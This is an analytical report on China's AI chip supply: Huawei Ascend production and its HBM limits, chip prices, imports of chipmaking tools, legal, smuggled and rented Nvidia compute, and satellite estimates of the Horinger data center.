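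In 2025, SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale. Huawei partly got around this problem by using the 950PR to process users' prompts and the 950DT to generate answers. The 950PR's design is more than a stopgap, since Nvidia sells a chip with nearly the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth, the RTX Pro 6000.

The table breaks down Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 by where their memory comes from. The third column is the number of chips multiplied by the memory in each.

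| Source of memory | Chips | Memory in finished chips, million gigabytes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, for the 950PR | 750,000 | 96 | Huawei's reported shipment target |
| Stockpiled HBM, for the 910C | 280,000 | 36 | Estimated purchases minus estimated use |
| Stockpiled HBM that smuggling in 2025 left unused, for the 910C | 150,000 | 19 | Distributors' revenue |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, for the 950DT | 240,000 | 23 | Forecasts of wafers and yields |
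| HBM smuggled in 2026, for the 950DT | 80,000 | 8 | Distributors' revenue |

In this count, the 950PRs provide less than a third of the chips' combined memory bandwidth, and only about 27 percent of the HBM is Chinese-made. A headline figure of 1.5 million Ascends therefore overstates both Huawei's independence from foreign suppliers and how much work its chips can do when bandwidth is the limit.

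Huawei could raise the total by making more 950PRs, since ordinary memory takes far fewer wafers per gigabyte. Its published plans through 2029 do not include this, according to Epoch AI, although a severe shortage could change them. The extra chips would be most useful to customers with enough faster chips to generate the answers.

### What prices add

Prices offer a check that does not depend on estimates of wafers or yields. In September 2026, Reuters reported on Chinese AI chip prices, citing three people familiar with the matter. The July prices for the 950DT below are calculated from the reported increase.

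| Huawei card | Earlier price, yuan | September price, yuan | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 167,000–208,000 in July | Over 250,000 | 20–50 percent |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 in January | Over 80,000 | About a third |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 in January | Over 110,000 | About 22 percent |

Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, three other Chinese chip designers, reportedly raised their prices for new chips as well.

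These increases alone don't show that Huawei is short of HBM, because growing demand can raise prices too. Memory has also become scarce worldwide, and Wang and colleagues expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027. Some increase in Chinese chip prices would therefore have been likely even without export controls.

The 950PR's price suggests that HBM alone does not explain the increases. If Epoch AI is right about its memory, the chip uses no HBM, yet its price rose by a third. More expensive ordinary DRAM and strong demand could each account for some of that increase. The 910C's price is a clearer sign of demand. Huawei bought most of the HBM for its remaining 910Cs in 2024, so later increases in memory prices did not affect the cost of those stacks, but it could still charge about a fifth more for the older chip.

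Deliveries also suggest that demand helped raise prices. According to one of Reuters' sources, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave ByteDance some chips it had intended to use itself. A fall in supply alone would normally reduce the number of chips sold as prices rose.

The gap between Chinese and foreign prices suggests a shortage of HBM in China in particular. A worldwide shortage makes HBM more expensive for everyone, but it does not explain why Chinese buyers would pay several times as much as others. The export controls explain the gap, because they reduce China's supply and add the cost of evading the rules.

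The other comparison is between the two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT costs at least three times as much as the 950PR, although both use the same processor dies. A shortage of dies would make both versions expensive, so it would not explain the gap. The difference is about 170,000 yuan ($25,000), or roughly $175 for each of the 950DT's 144 gigabytes of memory, almost 12 times the price that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM. Packaging and other components probably explain some of this, and the 950DT prices were quotes for a card that Huawei had not yet released. Even so, a premium that large is hard to explain unless fast memory is scarce and in high demand.

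The size of the recent increase also suggests that Huawei has raised its prices by more than its costs have risen. For HBM to explain a rise of 42,000 to 83,000 yuan per card, its price would have had to rise by $43 to $86 per gigabyte in two months. That is possible in a grey market, but the increase alone would be several times the full price that Epoch AI assumes.

The most likely explanation is that demand for compute is strong and Huawei cannot quickly expand its supply of HBM. The prices support the view that memory is the binding constraint, but we can't tell from them whether Huawei will make 100,000 950DTs or 300,000. They also come from anonymous sources in a single news report.

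Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300 assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000. If it costs more than $37,000, as newly reported, the B300 offers at least 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar, up from 3.4 times, and nearly 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese lab short of money would get much less compute from Huawei than the original price suggested, even if it could obtain the chips.

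## Tool imports: evidence on capacity two to five years ahead

CXMT can't make much more HBM, and SMIC can't process many more advanced wafers, until they have the chipmaking tools to do it. Sales of these tools are therefore an early sign of future capacity, but an imprecise one, because a purchase doesn't show which chips the buyer will make or how well the new line will run.

### From an order to a finished chip

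After ordering a tool, a chipmaker waits for delivery, then installs and tests it. The chipmaker then qualifies the new line by using trial wafers to prove that its chips meet their specifications. Output then rises as engineers add the remaining machines and correct faults.

An EUV machine takes 12 to 18 months from order to delivery, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), a Chinese business article about ASML's third-quarter results. The table combines that range with two estimates of the time from wafer to finished chip: five months from Epoch AI and eight from J.P. Morgan. The three rows in between are rough planning assumptions.

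| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Order to delivery | 12–18 |
| Installation and testing | 3–6 |
| Qualification | 3–12 |
| Ramp to full output | 6–24 |
| Wafer to finished chip | 5–8 |
| Total | 29–68 |

On these assumptions, a tool contributes fully to chip supply about two and a half to five and a half years after the order, or one and a half to four years after delivery. The short end applies to a factory copying a line it already runs, and the long end to a new factory with a new process. Machines that arrived in mid-2024 would reach full output between late 2025 and the second half of 2028, and those that arrived in mid-2026 would do so between late 2027 and the second half of 2030.

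Chinese buyers can't get EUV machines, so the imports to track are immersion machines, the DUV type that prints the finest lines by shining light through a thin layer of water. Deliveries of these could also slow. ASML plans to make 30 percent more EUV and immersion machines in 2027 and may add another 30 percent in 2028, but Huxiu reports that ASML's managers expect demand to exceed supply in both years. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) also describes customers who keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

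### From lithography machines to wafers

A count of immersion machines gives a rough upper limit on advanced wafers:

Wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine per month ÷ exposures per wafer

A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour for 500 hours a month makes 100,000 exposures. A chip with 20 fine layers needs 20 exposures if each layer takes one, but 40 if half of the layers take three. Each added exposure also requires more etching and often more deposition, so multiple patterning increases the number of other tools a factory needs.

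| Immersion machines on advanced lines | Wafers a month at 20 exposures each | At 40 exposures | At 50 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 125,000 | 62,500 | 50,000 |
| 70 | 350,000 | 175,000 | 140,000 |

At 40 exposures per wafer, 20,000 advanced wafers a month take 8 immersion machines and 60,000 take 24. Chinese factories have bought far more than that. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation published by the US House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, found that 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. For every 100 machines sold, that is 70 machines, which could print 175,000 advanced wafers a month if they did nothing else. That is roughly three times SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's capacity in 2026.

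Lithography imports are therefore consistent with every published estimate of China's advanced capacity, and can't show which is right. Most of the machines probably make older kinds of chips, and some may be idle until other equipment arrives, as SMIC's co-chief executive warned.

### What Chinese factories have bought

The House committee obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Together they have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of their combined revenue. The committee favors tighter controls, but its sales figures come from the companies themselves.

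ASML's unit sales changed the most.

| China's share of ASML machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26 percent | 45 percent | 70 percent |
| Dry (older DUV machines) | 36 percent | 52 percent | 64 percent |
| All lithography | 29 percent | 44 percent | 59 percent |

China accounted for only 36 percent of ASML's 2024 sales by value, because it can't buy EUV machines, which are the most expensive. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) lists the same share for Applied Materials and as much as 44 percent for Tokyo Electron. Lam's share works out to about 42 percent, since the committee says $3.7 billion of Lam's sales made up 25 percent of its worldwide revenue and 59 percent of its revenue from China.

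In October 2025, ASML (2025) predicted that its sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026. China's share nearly halved, from 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, as the Taipei Times reported, to 23 percent a year later, but ASML's total sales grew from €7.5 billion to €11.7 billion. If both percentages refer to total sales, Chinese purchases fell by only about 14 percent, from about €3.2 billion to €2.7 billion. If the 42 percent covered only machines, not servicing, Chinese purchases rose from about €2.3 billion.

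ASML's forecast for the whole year has the same problem. In July its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, still expected China to provide about 20 percent of 2026 sales, according to TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右，相比此前预期没有变化*. But ASML had raised its sales forecast from between €36 billion and €40 billion to between €43 billion and €45 billion, and has since raised the lower end to €44 billion. At the midpoints, 20 percent of sales has risen from €7.6 billion to €8.9 billion, a 17 percent increase that the unchanged percentage doesn't show.

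Worldwide statistics, such as those from the industry association SEMI, show how quickly the rest of the market is growing. *Global semiconductor equipment billings hit US$36.55bil in 1Q26*, a June 2026 news item, reports a quarterly total that comes to about $146 billion a year. As the market grows, China's share can fall even if it buys as much as before.

### What the totals leave out

Most of the money goes to tools for older processes or tools that suit both old and new ones. The export rules impose a countrywide ban only on the most advanced tools. A Chinese factory that is not under restrictions can legally buy other equipment, including what the House committee calls "node-agnostic" tools, which work for several generations of chips. Dassen said the additional Chinese demand in 2026 was mainly for logic chips, but that category includes simple controllers as well as AI processors.

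Data on the buyers narrows this down a little. State-owned companies provided 69 percent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so foreign-owned factories in China can account for at most 31 percent. Companies under US restrictions by February 2025 had provided 45 percent of Chinese revenue since 2022 at four of the five toolmakers. These companies include SMIC and several firms the committee links to Huawei, but they also make older chips.

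Tool purchases can also shift from restricted companies to new ones. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies that would be restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee thinks new firms replaced the restricted ones. Its list of customers common to all five toolmakers includes SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which it describes as part of Huawei's network. Estimates of SMIC's capacity leave out these companies' factories, and tool sales are one of the few sources of evidence on them.

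The machine's model also matters. The Dutch government barred ASML's three best immersion machines from China in late 2023. In 2024, Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. SMIC can use the 1980i to make 7-nanometer chips, though apparently with lower efficiency and yield. The buyers may have been replacing the banned models, expanding production of older chips or stocking up before a wider ban.

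Stockpiling makes imports a poor guide to the timing of new capacity. Suppose a chipmaker needs 10 machines a year but fears a ban, so it buys 30 in one year and none in the next two. Its imports fall to zero, yet it can still install 10 machines each year. Averaging imports over several years reduces the error, but a forecaster still has to guess how many machines are in storage.

Capacity can also rise or fall without new machines. ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 68 percent from a year earlier, and Huxiu attributes this largely to customers upgrading machines they already had. But if a shortage of parts reduced a machine's working time from 500 hours a month to 400, its wafer output would fall by a fifth.

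US rules prohibit Americans from servicing tools in China's advanced factories without a license. ASML has a repair center in Beijing and applied for US licenses to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. BIS had not approved any of the applications the committee saw. But most of ASML's exports come from the Netherlands and need no US license, so the company may still be able to service these factories.

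Chinese customs records list imported machines by month, value and country of origin, so they can show a change in purchases before annual accounts do. But customs codes classify machines by function, not by the manufacturing process they will be used for. Even finer codes would not fully solve this, because the same 1980i lithography machine can make 28-nanometer chips in one factory and 7-nanometer chips in another.

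### Besi's bonding machines

Epoch AI uses sales by Besi, a Dutch toolmaker, as a sign of Chinese demand for hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder. Besi leads the market for hybrid bonding machines, and LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack processor dies, depends on the technique.

Through 2024, Besi repeatedly reported weak demand in China. China's share of its sales then rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. If Besi's quarterly sales had stayed level, Chinese purchases would have grown by two-thirds. Besi's orders that quarter reached a record €250 million, more than double those of a year earlier. Orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

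The timing fits Huawei's plans, but the figures don't show that Huawei was behind the increase. The order figures cover customers worldwide, and the Chinese share covers everything Besi sells, including machines for ordinary packaging. Chinese packaging firms also work for foreign chip designers. LogicFolding depends most on bonders that join whole wafers, and their main supplier, EV Group, is a private company that publishes no accounts.

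Export controls do not cover most of these bonding and alignment tools, but they do restrict some of the etching and deposition tools that make the vertical connections between layers. Epoch AI expects those tools to matter most when Huawei tries to stack three or more layers. Besi's figures are therefore a reason to take Huawei's two-layer plan seriously, though the first stacked Ascend is not due until 2030.

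### Chinese-made tools

Import data become less useful as Chinese factories buy more of their tools from domestic suppliers. The House committee puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their domestic market at 6 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese tools made up 35 percent of installed tools in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier.

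The share is only about 23 percent when measured by sales, according to 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean newspaper report. If the two percentages cover the same purchases, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Some of that gap probably comes from the kinds of tools Chinese companies make, since nearly all lithography machines, which are among the most expensive tools in a factory, are foreign.

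*China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but gross margins mostly did not rise. Thin margins are less of an obstacle for companies with state support, and the committee estimates that China's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds.

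*Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that Chinese toolmakers gained share in 2025 in machines that etch or clean wafers, deposit thin films or implant ions in the silicon. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas, so the average Chinese share can rise a long way while production lines still depend on imported lithography machines.

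China's 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. By October 2025, according to the House committee, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable machine of either kind, although SMIC was reportedly testing a DUV prototype from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the toolmaker SiCarrier. In July 2026, shares of ASML and Applied Materials briefly fell about 7 percent on a rumor of a Chinese DUV breakthrough. The drop showed how nervous investors were, but it is not evidence of a breakthrough.

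ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He knows the technology well but has a reason to reassure shareholders.

Optics are a major obstacle. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it could hardly stay in business without Zeiss. Chinese toolmakers have no equivalent supplier. Epoch AI doesn't expect usable Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. On the assumptions in the first table, even a machine delivered at the start of 2031 wouldn't reach full output until between mid-2032 and early 2035, and a new type of machine would probably take longer to qualify than a familiar one.

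### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics argue that the controls guarantee Chinese toolmakers a market. A factory that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to try an unproven Chinese one. If the controls block the foreign tool, the factory's engineers help the Chinese supplier find and fix faults, which improves the next version. The Korean report says US controls sped up the switch to Chinese tools, but it mentions a worldwide tool shortage, which would also have pushed buyers toward Chinese tools.

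Tavenner's figures offer some support for this argument. Chinese toolmakers gained share in etching and deposition, where US rules restrict many sales, but lost it in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools, many of which China can still import freely. We would expect this pattern if controls were driving the switch, and Besi's growing sales in China also fit it. But other differences between these markets could explain it too, and lithography is a large exception, because Chinese toolmakers have made some of the least progress there even though it faces some of the strictest controls.

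Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign tools, since the 2015 roadmap came years before the broad restrictions of 2022. The House committee argues that further limits would not change China's goals, because toolmaking is already a top priority and Chinese toolmakers may have as much capital as they can usefully spend. It also notes that SMIC's advanced capacity has expanded little since the US government first restricted the company in 2020. Blablová and Rahman argue that inferior equipment makes Chinese chips more expensive, citing yields of 90 percent at TSMC and below 50 percent at SMIC, although yields also depend on the size and design of the chip.

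Chinese factories' purchases of foreign tools also grew by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, when the controls were already in force, so the factories still wanted foreign tools where they could get them. The growth also shows that the controls were only partial, which makes it hard to judge what stricter ones would do. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied only 22, though the approved tools were probably for older chips.

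Both sides can be right over different periods. Suppose a country would add 100 units of chipmaking capacity a year with unrestricted imports. Controls cut that to 60, but domestic tools add 5 units in the first year, then 15, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in the next five. From the fourth year on, the country adds more capacity each year than it would have without controls, but its total capacity stays lower until the sixth. The example favors the critics by assuming that the country would have made no tools without controls.

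The dispute matters little for forecasts that end in 2028. On the assumptions in the first table, a chipmaker has to order a tool by about mid-2026 for it to reach full output by the end of 2028. Faster progress by Chinese toolmakers would mostly affect forecasts for 2030 and later, where the effect could be large, particularly if the progress extended to lithography.

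## Chips bought, smuggled or rented abroad: supply that factory data miss

A new chipmaking tool takes years to increase China's supply of AI chips, but imported chips can be running within months, and a lab can use rented ones as soon as it signs a contract with a data center that has them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter export controls, forecast in October 2026 that US-designed chips would provide about 65 percent of the compute available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. If that forecast is right, a count of Chinese factory output would miss about two-thirds of the total.

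### Legal imports

Legal sales need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the October 2023 US export limits, but the chip lost US approval and later China's.

In early 2025, three Chinese companies had orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP calculated that these would more than double China's stock of the chip. The Commerce Department's license requirement stopped deliveries in April. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticized the decision, arguing that such moves might buy time but were no substitute for a strategy. Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, none to Chinese customers in the next quarter, and about $50 million in the one after that. At roughly $12,300 per chip, the price implied by the orders, quarterly sales fell from about 370,000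 chips to about 4,000.

Washington had agreed in July to license the H20 again but approved only limited quantities, according to IFP. Beijing had also turned against the chip. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its alleged security risks. A forecast based only on the US announcement would have been far too high.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China and Macau. Exporters must show that a sale will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips must also pass independent testing in the United States. The policy caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity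 shipped for use in the United States. If US customers took 1 million H200s, China and Macau together could buy up to 500,000. Nvidia does not publish its US sales of the H200, so outsiders can only estimate the cap.

Beijing's position was again unclear. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s in, and about two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that supply was running short through both of China's routes to Nvidia compute, renting abroad and buying export-compliant cards. These reports contain no evidence of the roughly 480,000 H200s that Grunewald's forecast for 2026 implied.

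A forecast still has to account for the H200, because a single approval could add as much computing power as a year of Chinese production. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100e. IFP's estimate, quoted by the Hudson Institute, is much lower, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. A shipment of 400,000 H200s would match the top of IFP's range but make up only about 7 percent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year. Huawei would need far more HBM to add as much computing power.

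The effect of an approval also depends on which chip it covers. The 1.3 million H20s ordered in 2025 are equivalent to only about 190,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to more than 1.5 million in memory bandwidth.

A ban takes effect at once, but an approval adds supply more slowly. Nvidia can ship chips in stock within weeks, but TSMC takes months to make new ones, using capacity that would otherwise go to newer products that US customers also want. The earliest signs of a change are new BIS license policies and instructions from Chinese regulators. In its quarterly outlook, Nvidia usually mentions whether it assumes any sales of AI chips to China, which is a useful check on both. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Congress is considering more controls on chip exports, and one bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let lawmakers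 review and block sales like these.

### Smuggled chips

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since it was against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many chips are smuggled.

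*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators asked about the most prominent case of suspected smuggling, which involves Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. AP reports that Nvidia and the Justice Department are both still investigating.

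Estimates of smuggled chips usually start with documented cases. An analyst collects indictments and press investigations, notes how many chips of each type went missing or were diverted, removes duplicates, and converts the rest to H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI used this method to estimate that nearly 300,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, equal to about a quarter of the compute the country had acquired from legal imports and its own factories.

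The analyst then has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators and journalists have found a little under half of it, the total is close to Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total compute. If they have found a fifth, the total is 1.5 million, near the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range. No one can measure the detected share directly, and it may change as smugglers learn or enforcement improves. Court cases can also overstate the total, because an indictment may describe chips that authorities stopped before they reached China.

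In an earlier working paper from the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The later median is almost five times as high, but it covers more than one year and counts H100e instead of chips, so the difference does not measure how fast smuggling grew.

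Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. When one country exports goods to another, both record the shipment, so a large mismatch suggests that someone has disguised the goods or their origin. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis, Juniewicz treats this $3.2 billion gap as a warning sign. Assuming each H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, only an eighth of Epoch AI's median. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, since customs offices may classify the same server differently or record goods in transit under different countries.

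Records inside China can show where chips end up. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that restricted Nvidia chips likely still reach China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia, and it traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. At the same assumed price, that company's imports would equal about 115,000 H100s. They count as rented compute if the company kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them out, or as smuggled chips if it sent them on to China. Counting them under both headings would overstate the total by more than 100,000 H100e.

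Resale prices are available soonest but are the hardest evidence to interpret. Downing reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. If the rack holds 72 chips, each costs about $39,000, no more than the ordinary price that Epoch AI assumes. If it holds 32, each costs about $88,000, which would suggest a serious shortage. As with Huawei's cards, growing demand could explain part of any increase.

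The largest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on December 4 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including servers, networking and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. A B300 takes more power, perhaps 2 kilowatts, but does far more computing, so the same power used for B300s would equal about 1.9 million H100e. The first result falls within Epoch AI's range and the second above it, but SemiAnalysis' figure covers most of another year of smuggling. Grunewald's forecast of roughly 120,000 H100e from smuggling and illegal foreign production of Ascends in 2026 now looks low.

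Smugglers can switch to another country or shell company within months, so closing one route may reduce supply only briefly. Prices react first, trade statistics follow within a few months, and indictments can come years after the shipments. The proposed Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are, which would give investigators better data, though mostly on new chips.

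### Compute rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. The main market is Southeast Asia. In the analysis *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental business.

According to ServerNews's account of an October South China Morning Post article, IFP also put the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The table converts this and other estimates into B300-equivalents at both 2.5 H100e per chip (16-bit arithmetic) and about 3.4 (total processing performance).

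| Estimate of rented compute | H100e | B300-equivalents at 2.5 | B300-equivalents at 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, low | 670,000 | 270,000 | 200,000 |
| ChinaTalk, central | 1 million | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| IFP, 2026 | 1 million | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| IFP, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 1.1 million | 830,000 |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, high | 9 million | 3.6 million | 2.7 million |

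IFP's December 2026 report gives a figure of 670,000 B300-equivalents, which equals 1.7 million H100e with the first conversion factor and 2.3 million with the second. Both values lie between IFP's two October figures. The two reports are compatible if the December figure refers to some point in 2027. The 670,000 in the first row is an unrelated figure in H100e, so it describes much less compute.

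The first and last rows come from the same analysis. The high figure is an upper bound that assumes Chinese companies could rent all the cloud compute that American labs don't. The low figure is based on reported deals and, according to the analysis, is closer to the truth. One deal could account for most of the low figure. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, called ByteDance the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle and wrote that their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 625,000 H100e. Estimates based on reported deals leave out any deals the press has missed, and may include announced clusters that are late or shared with other customers.

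The November rule puts most of this compute at risk because, as Garcia Herrero notes, its low threshold covers almost any AI data center. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies to chips that an operator bought for other customers and later reassigns to Chinese customers. The rule does not shut down existing data centers, but those without a license by the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year would probably give up its Chinese customers to keep its supply, while one with no plans to expand might keep those customers. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS' claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

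IFP published its October forecast before the rule, so its figure for 2027 is better read as an estimate of compute without the rule. IFP expected China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e, with rented chips supplying 1.8 million of the increase. If rentals stayed at 1 million and nothing else changed, the total would reach 7 million. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, it would be 6 million. They might replace some of the lost rentals by smuggling chips or ordering more from Huawei, but Huawei is too short of memory to replace much.

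Growth is likely to suffer first, because new clusters need new chips. By early November, before the rule, Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business, according to Downing. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia, after the rule took effect, that it was temporarily suspending shipments. If the suspension lasts into the spring, the forecast of 2.8 million will be hard to reach whatever BIS decides about existing data centers.

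The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by extending export control law to remote access, so that the government could regulate chip rentals as well as the chips themselves. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including this bill. A law would be harder to reverse than an interim rule, which BIS could loosen as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

Forecasters had some warning of the November rule. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice. The next indicators are BIS's license decisions before February 17, 2027, and whether Nvidia resumes shipments to the region. Data center construction is a slower indicator, because operators can find other tenants for buildings planned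 for Chinese customers.

Chinese labs benefit from some foreign compute that they don't rent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others release models that anyone can download and run. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Companies that earn more than $20 million a year from serving Moonshot's Kimi K3 must negotiate terms with the lab. American chips therefore run Chinese models, and can earn money for the labs, without appearing in any estimate of Chinese compute. When other companies serve these users, the labs can also keep more of their own scarce chips for training.

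## Installed compute: checking supply estimates against data centers and sales

If the production estimates are right, the chips should be in data centers with enough power to run them, and the sellers should have been paid for them. Satellite images and revenue figures therefore provide a check based on chips already running or sold, rather than on wafers and memory.

### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

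Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) uses commercial satellite images to estimate how many AI chips the campus runs.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. They calculated from the type, size and number of cooling units at the other four buildings that those buildings could support up to 286 megawatts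 of computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Several cooling fans left these traces, and one image seemed to show water vapor above a tower. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running. The fourth should follow in December, three months after a local government announced that it was complete.

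A running building can still have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry with a timeline for each building, applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent. That lowers the 286 megawatts to 216, including 170 from the three running buildings.

The last step was to convert power into a number of chips. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag from sale to installation, to work out which chips were available for each building. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Together these amount to 81,000 H100e.

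| New building starts running | Campus total, H100e | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (expected) | 141,000 | 351 |

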